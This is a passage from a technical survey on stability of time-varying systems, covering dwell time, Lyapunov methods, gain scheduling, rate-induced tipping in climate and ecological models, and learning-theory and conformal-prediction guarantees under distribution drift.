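which is 0.51 seconds for the disc. Control engineers call this minimum time between switches the *dwell time*. Here the guarantee is almost exact: if the disc jumps through a suitably chosen angle every 0.50 seconds, some disturbances never die out. A jump can put any disturbance back in the direction of greatest growth, so the worst case that the calculation assumes can really happen. In the slow-variation proof the same assumption costs a lot, because a slowly turning disc cannot do this.

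A fixed minimum is often too strict, since a machine may need two quick switches followed by a long rest. Gao and colleagues trace the usual remedy, the *average dwell time*, to Hespanha and Morse in 1999. The number of switches in any interval of length T may be at most N₀ + T/τ, where τ is the average dwell time and N₀ is a reserve for quick switches. *Stabilizing switching signals* (2017) explains that once fast switching has used up the reserve, only one switch is allowed every τ seconds. According to *Stabilizing switching signals for switched linear systems* (2013), it is enough that

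τ > (ln μ)/(2λ₀).

Here μ (a different number from the one above) is the largest factor by which an energy-like measure of the disturbance can rise at a switch, and λ₀ is a decay rate shared by all the frozen systems. The 2 appears because this measure grows as the square of distance.

The dwell time given by this formula is safe as an average, but other dwell times may not be. In *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, Della Rossa and Tanwani (2024) give a counterexample in which a dwell time is safe as a minimum between switches but not as an average. Testing only evenly spaced changes therefore doesn't show that the same number of changes would be safe in clusters.

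### Brief instability

The results so far require every frozen system to be stable. Solo relaxed this requirement in a 1994 theorem, according to *Robustness of Uncertain Switching Nonlinear Feedback Systems against Large Time-Variation* (Sung, Patil and Safonov, 2020). The theorem allows some eigenvalues to have positive real parts for a while, provided that the real parts are negative on average and the system changes slowly. Sung and colleagues extend the idea to nonlinear feedback systems that move in steps. They limit the average change over the last N steps, which permits an occasional large change, and they also allow some of the frozen systems to be unstable.

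A system can be stable overall even if it spends more time in unstable settings than in stable ones, and *A general stability criterion for switched linear systems* (2009) gives an example. The strength of each effect matters as well as its duration. If one setting shrinks every disturbance at a rate of 10 per second and another enlarges it at a rate of 1 per second, the system can spend four fifths of its time in the unstable setting and still recover.

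However, slow change cannot stabilize a system that is unstable at every frozen condition. *Instability of slowly varying systems* (1972) proves a converse to the slow-variation theorem. If some eigenvalues have positive real parts and none comes close to the boundary between growth and decay, a system that changes slowly enough has solutions that grow without limit. Wu's disc is consistent with this result, because it is unstable at every angle and becomes stable only above 5.1 radians per second. The result does not apply to Solo's systems because their eigenvalues cross the boundary.

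Liu (2021), in *Unified stability criteria for perturbed LTV systems with unstable instantaneous dynamics*, combines smooth drift, jumps, unstable periods and errors in the model in one budget. Each contributes a cost, and the total over any interval must not grow faster than a fixed allowance per second. Liu's example repeats every 6.28 seconds. Its main part is unstable for the first 0.86 seconds of each cycle, then increasingly stable, and it jumps back at the end. Over one cycle the costs are:

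| Source of cost | Cost |
|---|---|
| Time spent unstable or too weakly stable | 0.52 |
| Model error | 0.40 |
| Drift and the jump | 0.55 |
| Total | 1.47 |
| Allowance | 1.50 |

The system only just meets the criterion, yet it is far from unstable. A direct calculation shows that every disturbance shrinks by a factor of more than 350 in each cycle. Liu notes that the criterion can be conservative, and that it treats all variation as harmful, so it cannot detect when variation helps to stabilise a system.

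Very fast variation needs a different approach, because none of the slow-variation bounds can show, for example, that Vinograd's disc is stable at 20 radians per second. In *Further Results on Stability of Linear Systems*, Shim and Liberzon treat systems in which some parts change slowly and others fast. They average out the fast part, apply a slow-variation criterion to what remains, and then check that the approximation error is too small to destroy stability. Intermediate speeds remain the hardest to certify, and they are the speeds at which Vinograd's disc fails.

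### Systems that change in steps

Some systems update in steps, with the next state equal to Aₙ times the present one. Hill and Ilchmann prove bounds for these as well. Suppose that each frozen system shrinks disturbances by half per step in the long run, with m = 3. Their theorem then guarantees stability if the matrix changes by less than 1/6 per step. Whenever m/2 is less than 1, as it is for m = 1.5, every step shrinks every disturbance. The matrix can then change by any amount between steps, as long as each step takes place under one of the tested conditions.

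*Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (2025) applies such a bound to a controller that learns while it operates. The controller re-estimates the machine it controls and adjusts its own gains, so it causes part of the drift itself. The paper proves stability with a result that goes back to Kreisselmeier's work in 1986. Over any n steps, the total change in the matrix may be at most a constant times √n, so a period 100 times as long may contain only ten times as much change. The constant can have any size, because the average change per step falls towards zero over long periods and so drops below any rate bound. The controller can therefore make large corrections early on, provided that its later corrections are smaller on average.

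### One Lyapunov function for every condition

Some stability proofs also need no limit on speed. The lemma from the slow-variation proof shows that the system is stable however fast the matrix varies, provided the matrix always differs from some fixed stable matrix by less than λ/m. For Vinograd's disc, this allows any jitter within 2.3 degrees of a fixed angle.

For larger changes, engineers look for a *Lyapunov function*, an energy-like quantity that always decreases along the system's motion and so proves stability. The usual candidate is V = xᵀXx, a squared distance in which the matrix X gives some directions more weight than others. Gießler, Strehle and colleagues (2025) state in *Dynamic State-Feedback Control for LPV Systems* that if one X makes V decrease under every frozen condition, the system is stable however fast the conditions change. This is because some frozen system determines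 the motion at each instant, and V decreases under all of them. Engineers call this property *quadratic stability*, and it is the case m = 1 again, with distance measured by V.

If the matrix depends linearly on the parameters and the parameters lie within a box, checking the corners is enough to cover the infinitely many conditions inside it. For the spring, this means checking only the softest and stiffest settings.

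But some systems have no shared function. Vinograd's disc cannot have one, because a shared function would prove it stable at every speed and it is unstable at 6 radians per second. Even a system that is stable at every speed may have no shared function of this quadratic form. The uncontrolled spring has one only if its stiffness varies by less than 0.20 in either direction. Yet direct calculation with the worst possible timing, stiff on the way in and soft on the way out, shows that the spring stays stable up to about 0.31. Between these two values, the spring is stable at any speed but the quadratic test cannot prove it. Functions of other forms sometimes can, though they are usually harder to compute.

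Relying on a shared function can also reduce performance. In the original example, the stiffness varies by 0.5 in either direction. A designer who wants a shared quadratic function for this range must raise the friction coefficient from 0.2 to 0.52, even though 0.33 would be enough to prevent growth under any timing. The controller has to supply the friction above 0.33 only to make the proof work.

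An engineer can calculate the best feedback gain for each frozen condition, where "best" means the lowest total of squared errors and control effort. But blending these gains does not guarantee the best performance, or even stability, between those conditions. Gießler and colleagues' controller instead moves its gain continuously towards the best value for the present condition, within fixed limits. If the design meets some further requirements, the gain settles at that value once the condition stops changing. To guarantee stability however fast conditions change, one shared function must work for every condition combined with every gain inside the limits, including combinations that may never occur. Wider limits can allow better gains but make a shared function harder to find.

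### Lyapunov functions that change with the condition

If an engineer knows that conditions cannot change arbitrarily fast, V can depend on the condition too. Its value then changes for two reasons, because the state moves and because the condition moves, and the proof has to include both. The spring shows how this works. Let k be its stiffness, y the position of the weight and v its speed, and take

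V = v² + 0.2yv + (k + 0.02)y².

This is close to twice the energy in the spring and the weight. Differentiating it and substituting the spring's equation gives

dV/dt = −0.2v² − (0.2k − k′)y².

V always decreases when k is constant, and it still decreases when k changes as long as k′ is less than 0.2k. The spring is therefore stable if the rate at which its stiffness rises stays below 20% per second by some fixed margin, however small. The spring can soften at any speed, since softening only removes stored energy. For θ = cos(Ωt), this condition guarantees stability up to Ω = 0.35, more than nine times the best limit obtained from m and λ.

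For Vinograd's disc, one can take the standard Lyapunov function, for which dV/dt = −|x|² when the disc is still, and let it turn with the disc. The turning adds at most 1.11|ω||x|² to dV/dt, so dV/dt stays negative up to |ω| = 0.90, which agrees with the true clockwise limit to four decimal places. Both this function and the number m come from frozen systems, but only the function reflects the directions in which disturbances grow.

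The limits compare as follows, in radians per second. The first row uses Desoer's bound, 4λ²/(3m⁴), as Gao and colleagues state it.

| Method | Turning disc: safe up to | Uncontrolled spring, θ = cos(Ωt): safe up to Ω = |
|---|---|---|
| Desoer | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| Shamma and Athans | 0.020 | 0.009 |
| Hill and Ilchmann | 0.078 | 0.037 |
| Lyapunov function that changes with the condition | 0.90 | 0.35 |
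| Speed at which instability actually begins | 0.90 | about 1.85 |

*Linear parameter-varying design* (LPV design) uses this idea to build controllers. *A Comparison of LPV Gain Scheduling and Control Contraction Metrics* (Wang, Tóth and Manchester, 2019) describes the method. The engineer first specifies the range of each condition and its largest rate of change. A computer then searches for a controller together with a Lyapunov function V that depends on the conditions and decreases for every permitted combination of condition and rate. In ordinary gain scheduling, the engineer designs the controller first and has to find out afterwards how fast the conditions may change.

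The method has drawbacks. A controller that must work when conditions change quickly has to satisfy more requirements, so it may perform worse when conditions are nearly constant. The engineer must also decide in advance how V may depend on the condition, and if the search for V fails, the system may still be stable. For example, the turning function for Vinograd's disc gives the same limit of 0.90 in both directions, although the disc is stable at any anticlockwise speed.

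### When the intended state moves

These theorems apply to linear systems, but real machines are only approximately linear near an operating point. Shamma and Athans (1988), in *Guaranteed Properties for Nonlinear Gain Scheduled Control Systems*, extend the slow-variation approach to nonlinear machines, but their guarantees also require disturbances small enough that the linear models stay accurate. Leith and Leithead, in *Gain-Scheduled & Nonlinear Systems*, object that such results may hold only in an excessively small region around the operating points.

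The scheduled quantity is sometimes part of the machine's own state. Airspeed, for example, helps determine the controller's gains, and the controller's actions in turn change the airspeed. The engineer treats airspeed as an outside condition during design, but in flight the feedback through airspeed adds what Wang and colleagues call hidden coupling terms. These terms can make the machine unstable even though the design passed its stability test.

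The intended state usually moves too as conditions change. In the examples above it was always zero, so a system that started there stayed there. But an aircraft needs a higher nose angle to stay level as it slows down, so its intended angle changes with speed. Wang and colleagues show that this movement adds a disturbance proportional to the drift rate. If the intended angle rises by half a degree per second and the aircraft corrects errors at a rate of 1 per second, its nose settles half a degree behind the intended angle. Doubling the drift rate doubles the lag, and a large enough lag takes the aircraft outside the region where its frozen checks apply.

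## Can fast change push a system out of a safe state that never disappears?

A system can safely lag behind a moving intended state as long as something keeps pulling it back. But most restoring forces act only within a limited region, and a system that lags far enough to leave that region may never return. This is called *rate-induced tipping*. The system falls out of the safe state because conditions change too fast for it to follow, even though a safe state exists at every moment. Rate-induced tipping doesn't require the transient growth behind Vinograd's example, and it can happen in a system with a single variable.

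### Three ways to lose a safe state

*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes rate-induced tipping from two better-known kinds. In bifurcation-induced tipping, changing conditions destroy the safe state or make it unstable, so the system leaves it however slowly conditions change. In noise-induced tipping, random disturbances push the system out, which can happen even at constant conditions. A frozen check at the right condition would reveal the first kind, and a long enough frozen check might reveal the second. Rate-induced tipping happens only when conditions change fast enough, so a frozen check that starts in the safe state will not find it.

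Ashwin and colleagues produce all three kinds in a simple model of the Earth's average temperature. The model has a stable warm state and a threshold below it. Below the threshold, growing ice reflects so much sunlight that the planet keeps cooling. As sunlight weakens, the warm state and the threshold move toward each other until they meet and vanish. Even if sunlight is constant, random fluctuations can push the temperature below the threshold.

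For rate-induced tipping, the model's reflectivity settings change smoothly from one pair of values to another. With the published numbers, the warm state rises from about 18°C to 30°C and the threshold from about 8°C to 20°C, so the gap between them hardly changes. When the rate parameter is 0.18 per year, the temperature falls behind the warm state but catches up. At 0.19, the rising threshold overtakes the temperature, and the climate fails to return to the warm state.

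### The critical rate

The simplest example in the same paper has one variable x and one condition λ:

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ.

With μ = 1 and λ held fixed, x can rest at −λ − 1 or −λ + 1. The lower value is the safe state, and small disturbances around it shrink at a rate of 2 per unit of time. The upper value is a threshold, above which x grows without limit. Changing λ shifts both values by the same amount, so a tester finds the same recovery rate and the same distance to the threshold, also 2, at every fixed λ.

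Now let λ rise at a constant rate r, and let y = x + λ, which measures x relative to the moving states. Then

dy/dt = y² − μ + r.

If r is less than μ, this equation has a stable resting point at y = −√(μ − r), so x follows the safe state at a fixed distance. At the critical rate, r = μ, the resting point merges with the threshold. If r is larger, the right-hand side is always positive, so y grows from any starting point.

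With μ = 1 and r = 0.5, y settles at −0.71 instead of −1, so x lags the safe state by about 0.29 but keeps following it. With r = 1.5, a system that starts in the safe state crosses the threshold after 2.7 time units and goes to infinity after about 3.6. If λ stopped rising before the crossing, x would still return to the safe state.

Between the safe state and the threshold, x moves back toward the safe state at a speed of 1 − y², which is never more than 1, so it cannot keep up with a safe state that moves away faster than that. This limit does not depend on how far the safe state moves in total. At r = 0.5, λ can rise by a million and x will still be only 0.29 behind the safe state, whereas at r = 1.5, x crosses the threshold once λ has risen by about 4.

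Estimating the critical rate from the frozen results alone gives a value four times too high. A recovery rate of 2 suggests a lag of r/2, which would reach the threshold at r = 4. The true critical rate is lower because the pull towards the safe state weakens as x moves away from it. The slow-variation theorem doesn't help either. Here its matrix A is the single number −2 at every λ, so the theorem's measure of change is zero.

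The critical rate also depends on where the system starts. If a disturbance has already moved x three quarters of the way to the threshold, Ashwin and colleagues' formula gives a critical rate of 0.75 instead of 1.

### Recovery against drift

For systems that change in steps, Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues (2026), in *Koopman Early Warning Signals for Bifurcation and Rate-Induced Tipping*, write down how the *tracking error* develops. This is the difference e between the system's actual state and the safe state s for the present conditions:

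eₜ₊₁ = Jeₜ + (sₜ − sₜ₊₁) + remainder.

The first term is the old error that remains after one step of local recovery. The bracketed term is the shift of the safe state during that step, and the remainder contains noise and nonlinear effects.

Suppose the safe state moves by 1 at each step and recovery halves the error, so J = 0.5. The lag grows from 0 to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and approaches 2. If recovery removes only a tenth of the error, J is 0.9 and the lag approaches 10. In general, the lag approaches the shift per step divided by 1 − J. If the threshold is 5 away, this estimate suggests that the first system will keep up with the safe state and the second will not, although both are stable under every fixed condition. The first two terms alone never produce tipping, because they give a finite lag under steady drift. Tipping happens when that lag carries the system to where recovery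 is weaker or has reversed.

A system can fall further and further behind its safe state without tipping. *Rethinking the Definition of Rate-Induced Tipping* (Hoyer-Leitzel and Nadeau, 2021) gives an example in which the safe state accelerates exponentially and the lag grows without limit. All solutions still approach one common path, and no critical rate exists.

Not every system escapes abruptly at its critical rate. *Hopf Bifurcations in Fast/Slow Systems with Rate-Dependent Tipping* (Hahn, 2016) studies systems that begin to circle the moving safe state above a certain rate. The circles widen quickly but continuously as the rate increases, so the rate at which this counts as tipping depends partly on how large a departure is acceptable.

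Fast change can push a system out of a safe state temporarily or permanently. *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping* (Ritchie and Sieber, 2015) describes a temporary case, a model of peat soil that has one stable state at every fixed temperature and returns to it from any starting point. Warming above a critical rate still sets off a sharp release of carbon. The departure is permanent in *A minimal model for rate-induced tipping to extinction* (2026), where two populations survive when the rate parameter is 0.01 but both die out when it is 0.03.

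### Changes that come to a stop

In the example with x and λ, the drift never ended. Ritchie and Sieber instead let λ rise smoothly from 0 to 3, changing fastest in the middle. The critical peak speed is then 3, because x can survive a short period of faster change. For a total rise of D, the same calculation gives a critical peak speed of D/(D − 2), so when the change ends, the critical speed depends on how far λ moves.

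| Total rise in λ | Peak speed above which x escapes |
|---|---|
| 2 or less | None: x follows at any speed |
| 2.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.25 |
| Unlimited | 1 |

With noise, the system can escape even when the drift stays below the critical speed. Ritchie and Sieber set the peak speed to 2.8, just below critical, and added weak random disturbances. About 36% of the runs escaped, but none would have without noise. With noise but a constant λ, the standard formula they quote gives an average wait of more than 10⁷² time units before escape. The system would therefore have passed both a test with noise at frozen conditions and a test with drift but no noise.

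As with Vinograd's disc, a faster change can be safer than a slower one. In *Parameter shifts for nonautonomous systems in low dimension*, Ashwin, Perryman and Wieczorek (2015) construct a system whose safe state rises from about 0.2 to 2 and then returns to 0.2 as conditions change. At low speeds, the system follows the safe state up and back. At intermediate speeds, it falls behind, ends up below a threshold that appears partway through, and finishes in a different state. At high speeds, the change ends before the system has moved much, and the safe state is back near where the system started.

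The boundary between safe and unsafe speeds can also be a fractal, with structure at ever finer scales. *Fractals in rate-induced tipping* (Wang, Zheng and Altmann, 2026) gives conditions under which this happens. Near such a boundary, passing a safety check at one speed is little evidence that the system is safe at a slightly different speed.

### Why the usual warning signs can miss it

Warning signs often appear before bifurcation-induced tipping. The system behaves like a ball in a bowl that slowly flattens. The ball takes longer to return after each random knock, so successive measurements become more alike (autocorrelation rises) and spread more widely (variance rises). Ritchie and Sieber picture rate-induced tipping as a bowl that keeps its shape but moves sideways, so that the ball rides up its wall. Ashwin and colleagues therefore saw no reason to expect these warning signs.

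Warning signs sometimes still appear. When λ rises steadily, disturbances around the lagging path fade at a rate of 2√(1 − r), which is 1.41 at r = 0.5 and approaches zero at the critical rate. Measuring recovery during the drift could reveal this slowdown, although every frozen measurement gives 2. In Ritchie and Sieber's noisy runs, autocorrelation had only just begun to rise when λ was changing fastest, and variance rose later. Both still rose before most escapes, which came about 1.5 time units after the fastest change. *Dynamical Stability Indicator based on Autoregressive Moving-Average Models* (2022) reports a clear rise in both before rate-induced tipping in a simple model of Atlantic Ocean circulation, though it relies on an estimate of when the tipping occurred.

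Rising autocorrelation and variance can also be false alarms. In August 2026, Nathaniel and colleagues compared runs that tipped with runs that did not. In a model oscillator with a moving safe state, autocorrelation and variance rose in both groups. Variance also rose in both groups in a simple model of the Atlantic circulation, where the groups differed only in how fast fresh water entered the ocean.

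Their alternative uses Koopman theory, which describes a complicated system through measurements that evolve by a linear rule. They fit this rule to a sliding window of data, keep its dominant patterns, and record its error in predicting the next step. For rate-induced tipping, they include the outside driver, such as the inflow of fresh water, among the measurements. They prove that if the rule captures how the system recovers near its safe state, any movement of that state that the rule fails to reproduce raises the minimum prediction error, after allowing for noise and nonlinear effects. In both the oscillator and the simple ocean model, this error rose much more in runs that tipped than in runs that did not.

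They then applied the method to ten simulations from a full NASA climate model. The Atlantic circulation stayed relatively strong in eight of them and became much weaker in two. With sea-ice flow through the Denmark Strait as the driver, the prediction error rose markedly around 2150 in the two weakening runs and stayed fairly small in the other eight. Autocorrelation did not rise consistently, and variance separated the two groups less clearly than prediction error did.

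This is weaker evidence about rate-induced tipping than the results from the simple models. Only two runs weakened, and all ten followed the same emissions scenario, so comparing them cannot show that the speed of change caused the weakening. The two that weakened also showed signs of weaker recovery, which suggests they lost some stability. Nathaniel and colleagues acknowledge that a rising error may be hard to interpret without non-tipping runs for comparison, and there is only one run of the real ocean. The method also depends on the choice of driver and measurements. If the linear rule describes the system perfectly, the error can stay at zero while the system tips.

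### When rate-induced tipping cannot happen

The 2015 paper by Ashwin and colleagues gives a condition that rules out permanent rate-induced tipping in one-variable systems, however fast conditions change. Under fixed conditions, a safe state's *basin of attraction* is the set of starting points from which the system settles into that state. A path of safe states is *forward basin stable* if the basin at each moment contains all the earlier safe states on the path. A system that falls behind is then still on the safe side of the threshold, and because it has only one variable, it always moves toward the current safe state. For the system with x and λ, the condition holds whenever λ rises by less than 2 in total.

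Testers can check this condition with λ frozen if they start the system where earlier settings would have left it. Starting it in the safe state for the settings under test reveals nothing about the threshold. In the temperature model, testers would start a planet at 18°C under the final settings, where the threshold is 20°C. The planet would cool, so the test would reveal the danger.

Ashwin and colleagues also prove that changing only one of the temperature model's two main coefficients cannot cause permanent rate-induced tipping at any speed. Both have to change together, so an evaluator who varied them one at a time would never see this kind of tipping.

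With two or more variables, forward basin stability no longer guarantees that a system will follow its safe state. *On Conditions for Rate-induced Tipping in Multi-Dimensional Dynamical Systems* (Kiers and Jones, 2018) gives a two-variable example that meets the condition and follows its safe state at r = 1 but escapes to infinity at r = 5. If the change had been instantaneous, the system would have been inside the final basin and would have recovered. But a system inside a basin may move away from the safe state before returning to it, and if conditions are still changing during that time, the basin's edge can move past the system.

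Kiers and Jones propose a stronger condition, *forward inflowing stability*. At each moment, the safe state must sit inside a bounded region, and the motion under frozen conditions must point strictly inwards everywhere on the region's edge. The regions may grow over time but never shrink, and the largest must fit inside the final basin. There must also be some room around the safe state at the start and end of the change. If these requirements hold, the system cannot leave its region however fast conditions change, so it is in the right basin when they settle.

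Suitable regions are hard to find in practice. The task is easier in systems where an increase in one variable never pushes another down, because comparing the positions of the resting states over time is sometimes enough. Both conditions apply to changes that eventually level off, and neither rules out an escape caused by noise.

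## What can learning theory promise when the data keep changing?

The results so far start from equations for how a system moves. Nobody has such equations for which patients will come to a hospital next winter or what users will ask a chatbot. Learning theory, the mathematics of drawing general rules from examples, starts instead from an assumption about the data. The standard assumption is that test cases and later cases are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Under this assumption, a model that makes 50 errors on 1,000 test cases very probably has a long-run error rate between 3.5% and 6.5%.

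Once the distribution changes, a test score can bound later errors only to the extent that later cases resemble the test cases. The usual measure of the difference between two distributions is the *total variation distance*, the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that never produce the same case. A distance of 0.1 can raise an error rate by up to 10 percentage points. For example, if a new infection accounts for a tenth of a hospital's patients, and the model misjudges all of those patients and still misjudges 5% of the others, its error rate rises from 5% to 14.5%.

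How quickly the data change doesn't matter for a fixed model, but it does for one that keeps learning, because that model needs time to replace its stored examples.

### How many old examples to keep

Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, illustrated the problem with a version of Rip van Winkle who wakes at intervals, judges one situation, and hears the right answer before going back to sleep. They asked how long he can nap and still judge well as the world changes. Their learner considers only its most recent examples and uses the rule that disagrees with the fewest of them.

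*An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) describes the trade-off in choosing the number of examples, W. The drift rate, Δ, is the largest total variation distance between the distributions at consecutive steps. The learner chooses from a fixed class of rules whose complexity is measured by its VC dimension, d, the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. The class of linear rules that combine nine measurements with a threshold has d = 10.

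A small window lets a bad rule look good by luck, which adds an error of about √(d/W). A large window contains stale examples. An example from k steps ago comes from a distribution up to kΔ away from the present one, so the window as a whole is at most ΔW away. Leaving out constant factors, the total is

error ≈ √(d/W) + ΔW,

where "error" means the excess over the best rule in the class for the present data. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives W = (√d/(2Δ))^(2/3), and substituting this back gives

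error ≈ 1.9(dΔ)^(1/3).

With d = 10, the formula gives these values:

| Drift per step, Δ | Best window, W | Error from too little data | Error from stale data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 2,924 | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.09 |
| 0.0001 | 630 | 0.126 | 0.063 | 0.19 |
| 0.001 | 136 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | 29 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.88 |

When drift is 1,000 times faster, the best window is 100 times shorter and the error is ten times larger. The last row gives no guarantee, because a coin toss gets half of all yes-or-no questions right.

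Unlike the tipping systems, this learner has no critical rate at which it suddenly fails. But a maximum permitted error ε implies a maximum drift rate Δ of about ε³/(7d), so halving the permitted error requires drift eight times slower. The learner also has to adjust its window when the drift rate changes. If the rate rises from 0.00001 to 0.0001 and the learner still keeps 2,924 examples, its error is about 0.35, compared with about 0.19 if it adjusts the window.

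Helmbold and Long studied the easier case in which every label is correct and only the right rule changes. Bad rules are then easier to detect, so the first error falls like d/W, and the total is about √(dΔ) apart from a logarithm. Peter Bartlett's 1992 models let the whole distribution of cases and labels drift. For these models, Barve and Long proved in *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions* (1996) that a learner can stay within ε of the best rule if the drift rate is at most of order ε³/(d log(1/ε)), and that no learner can do so in general if the rate exceeds order ε³/d. Long removed the logarithm in *The Complexity of Learning According to Two Models of a Drifting Environment* (1999). *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (2015) also credits Long with the best general result for correct labels.

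These results concern how much a learner can extract from the data, but the computation may take too long. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies linear rules when each label has a limited chance of being wrong. With unlimited computing time, the excess error grows like √Δ. The paper's fast algorithm achieves Δ^(1/3), and the paper shows that fast algorithms probably cannot do better, because that would contradict a conjecture about which problems are computationally hard. At Δ = 0.000001, leaving out other factors, the excess error is 0.001 with unlimited computing time and 0.01 with the fast algorithm.

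### When nobody knows the drift rate

The best window depends on Δ, which is rarely known in deployment. Mazzetto and Upfal solved this with a method that starts from the latest example and keeps doubling the window. At each step, it compares the last r examples with the last 2r. If the two sets differ by more than chance would explain, the method stops and keeps the window at r.

Suppose a monitor uses the same idea to estimate a model's current error rate. It finds 12% over the last 400 cases but 8% over the last 800, so the older 400 had a rate of only 4%. That difference is too large to be luck, and the monitor should rely on the last 400. (The published method has a more cautious threshold, because its guarantee has to hold for every window size at once.)

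Mazzetto and Upfal prove that the resulting error is within a constant factor of the bound for the best window, without advance knowledge of the drift. But the user still doesn't learn how large the error is. Part of the error depends on how far the present distribution differs from the recent past, and the learner has only one example from the present, so if everything changed a moment ago, no method could detect it yet.

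### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. It works with any model. Suppose a model predicts how long patients will stay in hospital. An engineer records how far off its predictions were for 99 past patients whose data were not used in training. If the 90th smallest error is 2.3 days, the next patient's interval is the prediction plus or minus 2.3 days.

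The argument requires the 100 patients to be *exchangeable*, which means that every order of them is equally likely. The new patient's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the interval contains the true length of stay at least 90% of the time. This rate, called the coverage, holds even if the model is poor, though the intervals are then wide.

Drift breaks exchangeability, because late cases differ from early ones. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, measured the effect on two and a half years of Australian electricity data. Ordinary conformal prediction, set to cover 90% of outcomes, covered 85.2%. Coverage fell mainly in the middle of the period, when the quantity being predicted was noisier. When they shuffled the same data into random order, coverage rose to 89.9%. Shuffling removes the drift but keeps every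 data point, so this is good evidence that drift caused the shortfall.

Their remedy gives old cases less weight. If case i has weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and the cases are independent, they prove that

lost coverage ≤ 2 × Σ wᵢδᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ),

where δᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of case i and that of the new case. With weights that shrank by 1% per step into the past, coverage on the electricity data rose to 89.0%, with intervals about 7% wider. When they also gave recent data more weight in fitting the model, coverage was 89.3% and the intervals were narrower than the original ones.

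If the distribution moves by at most Δ per step and each past case's weight is multiplied by ρ at every step, coverage falls by at most 2Δ/(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.99 this bound is 200Δ, which is 2 percentage points when Δ is 0.0001 but 20 when Δ is 0.001. Lowering ρ makes the method forget faster and reduces this bound. But for a 90% target, if ρ is 0.9 or less, the past cases carry too little weight to determine an interval, and the method has to return every possible value. Choosing ρ therefore involves the same compromise as choosing the learner's window.

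After a sudden change, the loss in coverage is at most ρᵏ, where k is the number of steps since the change. With ρ = 0.99, this bound is still about 90 percentage points after ten steps and takes 299 steps to fall below 5. In a simulation with two sudden changes, Barber and colleagues found that ordinary conformal prediction averaged 83.5% coverage, with steep drops after each change.

The bound can also be too pessimistic, because the distances compare whole cases. Barber and colleagues prove a sharper version that compares only the model's errors. Drift that affects only measurements the model ignores does no harm.

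An engineer usually cannot calculate either version for a live system. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that estimating total variation distance is impractical without knowing the distributions' densities, and develops other ways to quantify the loss using unlabelled data. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the weighted bound holds for data with any dependence between cases, provided that the weights are fixed in advance and no old case outweighs the new one, but the distances may still be large.

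### A rule that corrects itself

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, avoid distances altogether. Let α be the target miss rate, say 10%. Their method keeps a working rate αₜ, builds each set as if αₜ were the target, and updates it once the right answer is known:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With their choice of γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which widens the next set, and a hit raises it by 0.0005, which narrows the next set. Nine hits cancel one miss, which pushes the long-run miss rate towards 10%.

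The working rate cannot wander far. Below 0, the method returns every possible answer, so the next set must be a hit and αₜ rises. Above 1, it returns an empty set, which must miss, and αₜ falls. Each hit or miss moves αₜ by a known amount, so this limited range also limits how far the count of misses can stray from the target. After T steps,

|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT).

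This bound holds for every sequence of data, at any drift rate, even if an adversary chooses the data. If αₜ starts at 10%, the right-hand side is 181/T. After 10,000 cases, the average miss rate is at most 11.8%. After 1,000 cases, it could be as high as 28%, and for the first 201 cases the bound doesn't rule out a miss every time.

A good average can also hide a long run of misses. Suppose a task becomes steadily easier, so that even shrinking sets contain the right answer 1,800 times in a row. The working rate αₜ climbs from 0.1 to 1, and the sets become tiny. Then conditions change suddenly, and the next 200 sets all miss. The miss rate over the 2,000 cases is exactly 10%, and αₜ is back at 0.1. The calm period made the failure much longer, because if αₜ had been 0.1 when conditions changed, the sets would have grown to include everything after at most 23 misses in a row.

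A larger γ shortens such runs. At γ = 0.05, the bound improves to 19/T, but three misses in a row can then push αₜ from 0.1 to below zero, so the sets swing between very narrow and uselessly wide. Gibbs and Candès show that in theory the best γ grows with the square root of the speed at which the ideal working rate changes, and the user does not know that speed.

In practice the method did much better than its guarantee. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the volatility of 12 stocks and report that it performed well on all of them. On the four stocks they show in detail, coverage over 500-day periods stayed within the range expected from chance. A version with a fixed working rate failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Still, ten misses in a row move a 500-day average by less than 2 percentage points, so a short burst of misses would not show up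 in these averages. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) likewise calls average coverage over the stream a weaker guarantee than the usual one.

Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, show the weakness of average coverage with a method that ignores the data. It returns every possible answer 90% of the time and an empty set the rest of the time, which meets a 90% coverage target on average. They therefore add up the size of the gap between actual and target coverage at each step, so that too much coverage at one time cannot cancel too little at another.

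Their own method recalculates its threshold from recent cases, at intervals that triple in length as long as conditions seem steady. If the share of misses departs too far from the target rate, it goes back to short intervals, so that new cases soon replace the old ones. It checks recent stretches with many different starting points, because in one long stretch the excess misses from one part could cancel the missing ones from another. If the threshold comes from a model trained on separate data, and the cases are independent, the average gap per step is at most about

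1/√T + (K/T)^(1/3),

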